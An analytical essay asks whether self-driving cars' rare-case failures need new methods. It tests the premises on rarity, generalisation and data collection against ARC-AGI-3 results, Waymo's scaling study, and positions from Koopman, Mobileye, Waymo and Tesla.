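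For the largest chatbots, handing even rare cases over to people would take a large staff. An estimated 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of suicidal intent. Spending ten minutes with each of them would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time staff trained for the work.

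## Do tail failures need new methods? The argument premise by premise

Handing rare cases over to people is expensive, so developers would rather build systems that deal with those cases alone. Engineers disagree about whether today's methods can produce such systems. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new method, because there are four grades of change that a developer can make:

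| What the developer changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the amount of data and computing | Drive ten times as many miles and train a larger network on them |
| The choice of data | Search recordings for hand-held stop signs, or generate scenes that contain them |
| The kind of model, or its training objective | Use a model that reasons in words before it acts, or train on the worst scenario instead of the average, as in scenario boosting |
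| The system around the model | Add a separate checker, another kind of sensor or remote assistants |

Nobody would call the top row a new method, but many people would call the bottom row one, even if the network stays the same.

The usual argument for new methods has three premises:

1. The failures that remain come from situations that hardly appear in the training data.
2. Learned systems do not carry over what they know to such situations.
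3. Developers cannot gather the missing data in time.

If all three premises are true, more data and computing of the same kind will not be enough. But that conclusion rules out only the option in the top row of the table. A developer could accept it and respond just by searching old recordings for rare scenes.

### Do the remaining failures come from rare situations?

Koopman writes that unless its equipment is defective, a car that makes a mistake has by definition met something it was "under-trained on". If so, the first premise can never be false, because every failure counts as proof that the training data lacked something. The premise then gives no information about where failures come from, and the second premise means only that learned systems do badly in situations where they do badly.

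Koopman expects people to object and answers that they are really disputing whether developers could improve the training. That is a good answer to a company that uses "edge case" as an excuse, but it does not support the argument for new methods, which depends on a claim about rarity that evidence could contradict.

Making such a claim requires counting training examples separately from failures. Suppose situations with fewer than ten training examples make up 1% of driving but half of all failures. The car is then about 100 times as likely to fail in those situations as elsewhere, which supports the premise. But the other half of the failures happen in situations with plenty of examples, where adding more may do little. Kandpal and colleagues counted training documents that matched quiz questions and found that accuracy fell as those documents became scarcer. For a driverless car, only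 the company has the data to do such a count.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides situations. Waymo's cars recognised the school buses they illegally passed in autumn 2025, so a shortage of school buses in training is a poor explanation. But one can describe the situation more narrowly, as a car waiting for a bus while its software wrongly registers the car as blocking the bus, and that may hardly ever have happened before. Any scene is rare if the description is detailed enough, so a fair count requires fixing the list of situation types before anyone looks at where the car fails.

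Retraining is another test of the first premise. If a car fails because it has had too few examples, more examples should fix the problem, but Koopman notes that they sometimes don't. Someone could reply that the developers added the wrong examples, but they could say that after any failed repair. Taken at face value, these cases count against the premise. They are also a more direct reason than rarity to want a different kind of model, because a network that is hard to correct would be a problem in common situations too.

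### Do learned systems carry over what they know?

People often cope with situations they have never seen before. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see. Driving between the person and the dog would have snagged the leash. Koopman thinks machine learning lacks this kind of common sense and imitates it unevenly at best.

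Patel put the opposite case to Karpathy in their October 2025 interview, as an objection that other people make. On this view, self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and on giving cars enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving cars down the road. Language models and vision-language models now supply both "for free", so deploying AI in a new field should be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

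Karpathy agreed that a general model brings more transferable intelligence than a system built for one task, but he was not sure how much comes without further work. He said that language models are still fallible and have many gaps to fill, and he did not think they provide "magical generalization completely out of the box". Earlier in the interview, he had said that agents do badly on tasks that go beyond what the internet covers, perhaps because they rely too much on memorised knowledge. He suggested removing some of that knowledge and keeping the problem-solving ability, which would mean a different kind of model.

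The two positions differ only in degree, and AI systems have improved a great deal at unfamiliar problems since then. The clearest measure is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than they did.

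Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best AI score was 0.51% when the games came out and 7.78% by July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the same setup in November.

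Astra reduced each game to a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented as it played. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, such as a maze solver. In a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. The second premise is false if it means that learned systems cannot handle situations they never trained on.

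### How much comes from the system around the model

The same network can do well or badly at these games depending on the setup it runs in. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. At its low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with this setup and 98.0% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues got a similar jump from older models. They built a program called Schema that makes a model write the rules of each game as code, check the code against what has happened so far, and use it to plan the next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with Schema, with no change to the network's parameters. Zeng and colleagues also reran the weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which helped a little but cannot account for most of the increase.

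These results make it hard to say what a "learned system" can carry over. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol already had most of the ability it needed, but an ordinary test did not bring it out. A developer who concluded from the 13% that the network itself was inadequate would have been wrong about the cause.

Doing well on one kind of unfamiliar problem also does not guarantee doing well on another. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists scores of 83.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 81.7% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test that uses static puzzles instead of games. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.44% and 2.55%, respectively. Part of the difference may come from the setups, because ARC Prize lists each model's best result and not every developer supplies its own setup.

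A system doesn't have to be large to score well, either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of a contest for open-source systems that can run offline scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

### From puzzles to roads

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games, like real tasks, involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. ARC Prize's report on Astra also accepts that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Several differences between the games and the real world matter for driving.

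A player can use one action to press a button and learn what it does, but a car cannot safely drive past a hand-held stop sign to learn what the sign means. The player also knows that the game is unfamiliar, whereas a car has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

Self-driving cars also have little time to decide. Waymo uses vision-language models to interpret situations far outside its ordinary training data, but finds them too slow and too poor at spatial reasoning to control a car. Its cars therefore drive with a fast network that uses the slower model's output as guidance.

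By the rule of three, a system that solved 300 levels without a failure could still fail on 1% of similar levels. A car that failed at 1% of school buses would be far too unreliable, even though that rate would be excellent on a puzzle test.

Driving may be easier than the games in one respect. The games' designers excluded anything that depends on culture or language, but the meaning of a hand-held stop sign is entirely cultural. Internet training data probably includes many descriptions of road workers and their signs, even if no car in the fleet has encountered one. Patel's argument is strongest here, because the situation is rare in driving data but not in text.

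Controlling robots is closer to driving than solving puzzles is. Anthropic reports, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most AI systems built specifically for robots. This is good evidence that general knowledge carries over to physical tasks. But a car on a freeway can't stop and wait while a model computes its next action, as a robot arm usually can.

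Driving through a scene also takes more than understanding it. Waymo says a vision-language model helps when, for example, a police officer is directing traffic by hand at a crash. But better understanding of gestures would not have prevented the May 2026 collision, in which the car recognised an officer's signal and then discarded it. The models that Wagner and colleagues tested showed a similar mismatch between the actions they described and the actions they took.

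The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. General models can now interpret many situations that are missing from driving data, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably, fast enough, and in a way that controls what the car does.

### Can developers gather the missing data in time?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye answer that if error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data. A company that doubled its data every year would need 133 years. With the exponent of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for language models, the company would need about 200 trillion times as much data, which would take 47 years to collect. If that exponent comes purely from coverage of a Zipf tail, choosing the best mix of examples would shorten this to about 34 years.

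None of these is a forecast for driving, because they apply an exponent for the average loss of language models to dangerous mistakes by cars. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, measured scaling for driving directly. The researchers trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. The training data came from about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers.

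For each of seven computing budgets, they looked for the network size that gave the lowest loss. The best number of parameters N and of training examples D grew with the budget C as

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times as much computing, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The exponents should add up to about 1, because the computing needed is roughly proportional to the network's size times the number of examples, and they do within the margin of error. At any given computing budget, the best driving network was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues think one reason may be that most driving data shows uneventful driving, such as going straight ahead, so a network needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

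The data exponent implies that ten times as much data requires about 190 times as much computing, if developers keep the best balance between network size and data. For a Zipf tail with s = 2, each nine takes 100 times as much data, and so about 35,000 times as much computing. A developer could use far less computing by keeping the network the same size, but would lose part of the benefit of the extra data.

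The most encouraging result came from simulated driving. Baniodeh and colleagues gave their networks a route and let them drive for 30 seconds at a time among other simulated vehicles. Failures fell steadily as the computing used in training grew. Earlier researchers had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving, but they had compared networks of different designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which used a public Waymo dataset, also found that larger networks predict traffic better when they have enough data.

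However, a failure in this study was not necessarily dangerous. The study counted a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver had. A car that waited too long at a junction counted the same as one that hit somebody. The tests used scenes chosen for interest and variety, which is better than ordinary driving for this purpose, but a situation that occurs once in ten million miles had only a 43% chance of appearing even once in the training data.

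Both the loss and the number of failures also fitted a power law plus a constant better than a plain power law, which means they fall more slowly as they approach a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether the floor is real. They suspect it comes from the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples and the simplified description of each scene that the networks received. They also warn that their budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

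The simplified description limits what the networks could learn about the tail. They received each road user as a box with a position, size, direction and speed, so a worker holding a stop sign would have looked much like anyone else standing by the road. No number of miles could have taught them the difference. They would need richer input, which means changing the system around the network rather than adding data.

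More driving data exists. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 48 times the distance in the study. If the networks could learn from all of it, the unseen share would fall to about a seventh of its original value for s = 2 and to a little over a quarter for s = 1.5. Neither is the tenfold reduction needed to add a full nine. Baniodeh and colleagues also excluded all miles driven by the software because they wanted the networks to imitate good human driving.

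Other people's driving can supply some of the missing data. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on the vehicles and pedestrians around the Waymo car, ten observed miles were as useful as two or three demonstrated miles. If a company added ten observed miles for every demonstrated one, it would have three to four times as much useful data. For s = 1.5, that would cut the unseen share by only about a third. The study also relied entirely on observations from the sensors of Waymo's own cars.

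The third premise is therefore right if the tail is heavy, the target is several nines away and little of what the system learns in other situations carries over. It depends on the second premise more than is clear from the argument. If a general model can already interpret a hand-held stop sign, the developer does not need thousands of examples of one, and a few hundred might be enough to test the car.

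### Where the companies and critics stand

Koopman does not expect anyone to solve the heavy-tail training problem in the foreseeable future and thinks that acceptably few failures are "easily a decade away", if possible at all. Generated data will probably help but not be enough. This is close to the testing ceiling that Koopman described in 2018. The 2026 article puts more hope in people, and argues that companies have in effect admitted defeat by relying on remote assistants. That goes too far, because a company can use assistants today and still expect better training to make most of them unnecessary.

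Mobileye takes a position between Koopman and the enthusiasts for scale. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call scaling necessary but not sufficient, and want developers to find specific weaknesses and train on those. They call the belief in scaling the "implicit playbook" across much of the field. But they also think several common techniques already strengthen the useful signal in training. These include adding maps and separate perception tasks, starting from networks trained on other images, and searching fleet data for rare events.

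Waymo also wants larger models. In August 2026 it recommended replacing many specialised modules with a few large models, so that the system learns what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". But it called its separate validation layer non-negotiable. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car has no way to "hit refresh" (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)).

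Over five years, Waymo has come to assign much more of the work to learned models. In a 2021 talk quoted in strangecosmos's blog post *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, Drago Anguelov, then Waymo's head of research, said that making machine learning robust where there are almost no examples was an open research problem, and that expert knowledge helped to make up for this. He later co-authored the scaling study. There is little sign of a further change within 2026. The August article repeats the theme of "demonstrably safe AI" from Waymo's December 2025 strategy paper.

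The same August article calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interprets this as a criticism of Tesla, which is trying this approach with Full Self-Driving. Waymo argues that a human supervisor handles unusual situations without noticing, so they don't show up in supervised miles. That is plausible, but Waymo also has a commercial reason to say it.

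Tesla is more optimistic. In October 2026 its head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, told analysts that the company has a clear path to millions of robotaxis, without saying when or where, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). He said the main obstacles were still technological, but thought they might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027. Elon Musk expected the business to become important to Tesla in the second half of 2027. These forecasts are not arguments about rare situations, but they commit Tesla to a date by which outsiders can judge its approach.

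Karpathy, who used to run that work, also considers Tesla's strategy more scalable than Waymo's. Tesla can collect data from its customers' cars. If a million of them each recorded 10,000 miles a year, they would cover in one year 37 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. For a tail with s = 1.5, a 37-fold increase in data adds only half a nine, so a larger fleet helps but is not decisive. The writer strangecosmos once believed in this approach but had concluded by late 2025 that it had not worked. Tesla has since launched the Cybercab in Austin, but nobody outside the company has the mileage data to tell whether the service has proved that conclusion wrong.

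Two further camps disagree about the model itself. Nvidia promotes driving models that reason step by step to handle rare situations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and that developers should combine them with explicit symbols and rules. Both can cite ARC-AGI-3, where the best models reasoned at length and expressed what they learned as logical rules and programs. But Astra devised its shorthand by itself, whereas Marcus has usually argued for building symbols and rules in.

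People who expect scaling to succeed often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua summarise its lesson as being that general methods that scale eventually win. After Fable 5.2's results with robots, Alex Albert of Anthropic predicted that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". But Sutton's view gives little support to simply recording more human driving. As Patel and Karpathy describe it, he thinks a learner should work things out from its own experience, as an animal does, and not by imitating people. Karpathy would welcome an algorithm that could do this but doubts that one exists.

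### Facts, and the meaning of "new"

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and better measurements could resolve them.

| Disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Do most remaining failures involve situations with few training examples? | A count of examples for each failure, using a list of situation types fixed in advance |
| Can general models handle rare road scenes dependably? | Tests on scenes the model has not seen, with a time limit, judged by what the car does and not by what the model writes |
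| Do dangerous errors keep falling as driving models grow? | A larger version of Waymo's scaling study that gives the networks camera images and counts collisions separately |
| Can supervised driving prepare a car to drive alone? | Tesla's crashes and mileage without a supervisor |

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Mobileye presents scenario boosting as an alternative to plain scaling, but the method's adversary is a learned agent that searches millions of hours of recordings, and both the agent and the search improve with more computing power. Someone who believes in the bitter lesson could call scenario boosting an example of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua nearly do so when they write that the lesson "isn't wrong" and that how developers scale matters as much as how far.

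The same thing happens with the system around a model. Schema took GPT-5.6 Sol from 13% to 95% without changing the network. People who agree on all the experiment's numbers can still disagree about whether a new method was necessary. It wasn't if methods are only ways of training networks, but an engineer who thinks of them as ways of building working systems would call Schema a new and unusually successful method.

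For cars, the difference in meaning affects what people expect to happen. Suppose that in 2028 a car handles roadworks well because a larger general model interprets the signs, a separate program blocks bad plans, and a remote assistant answers one question a week. Waymo could say that bigger models and a checker were enough, as it had planned. Koopman could say that training alone had failed, as predicted, because the car still needs the checker and the assistant. Neither would have to retract anything they wrote in 2026.
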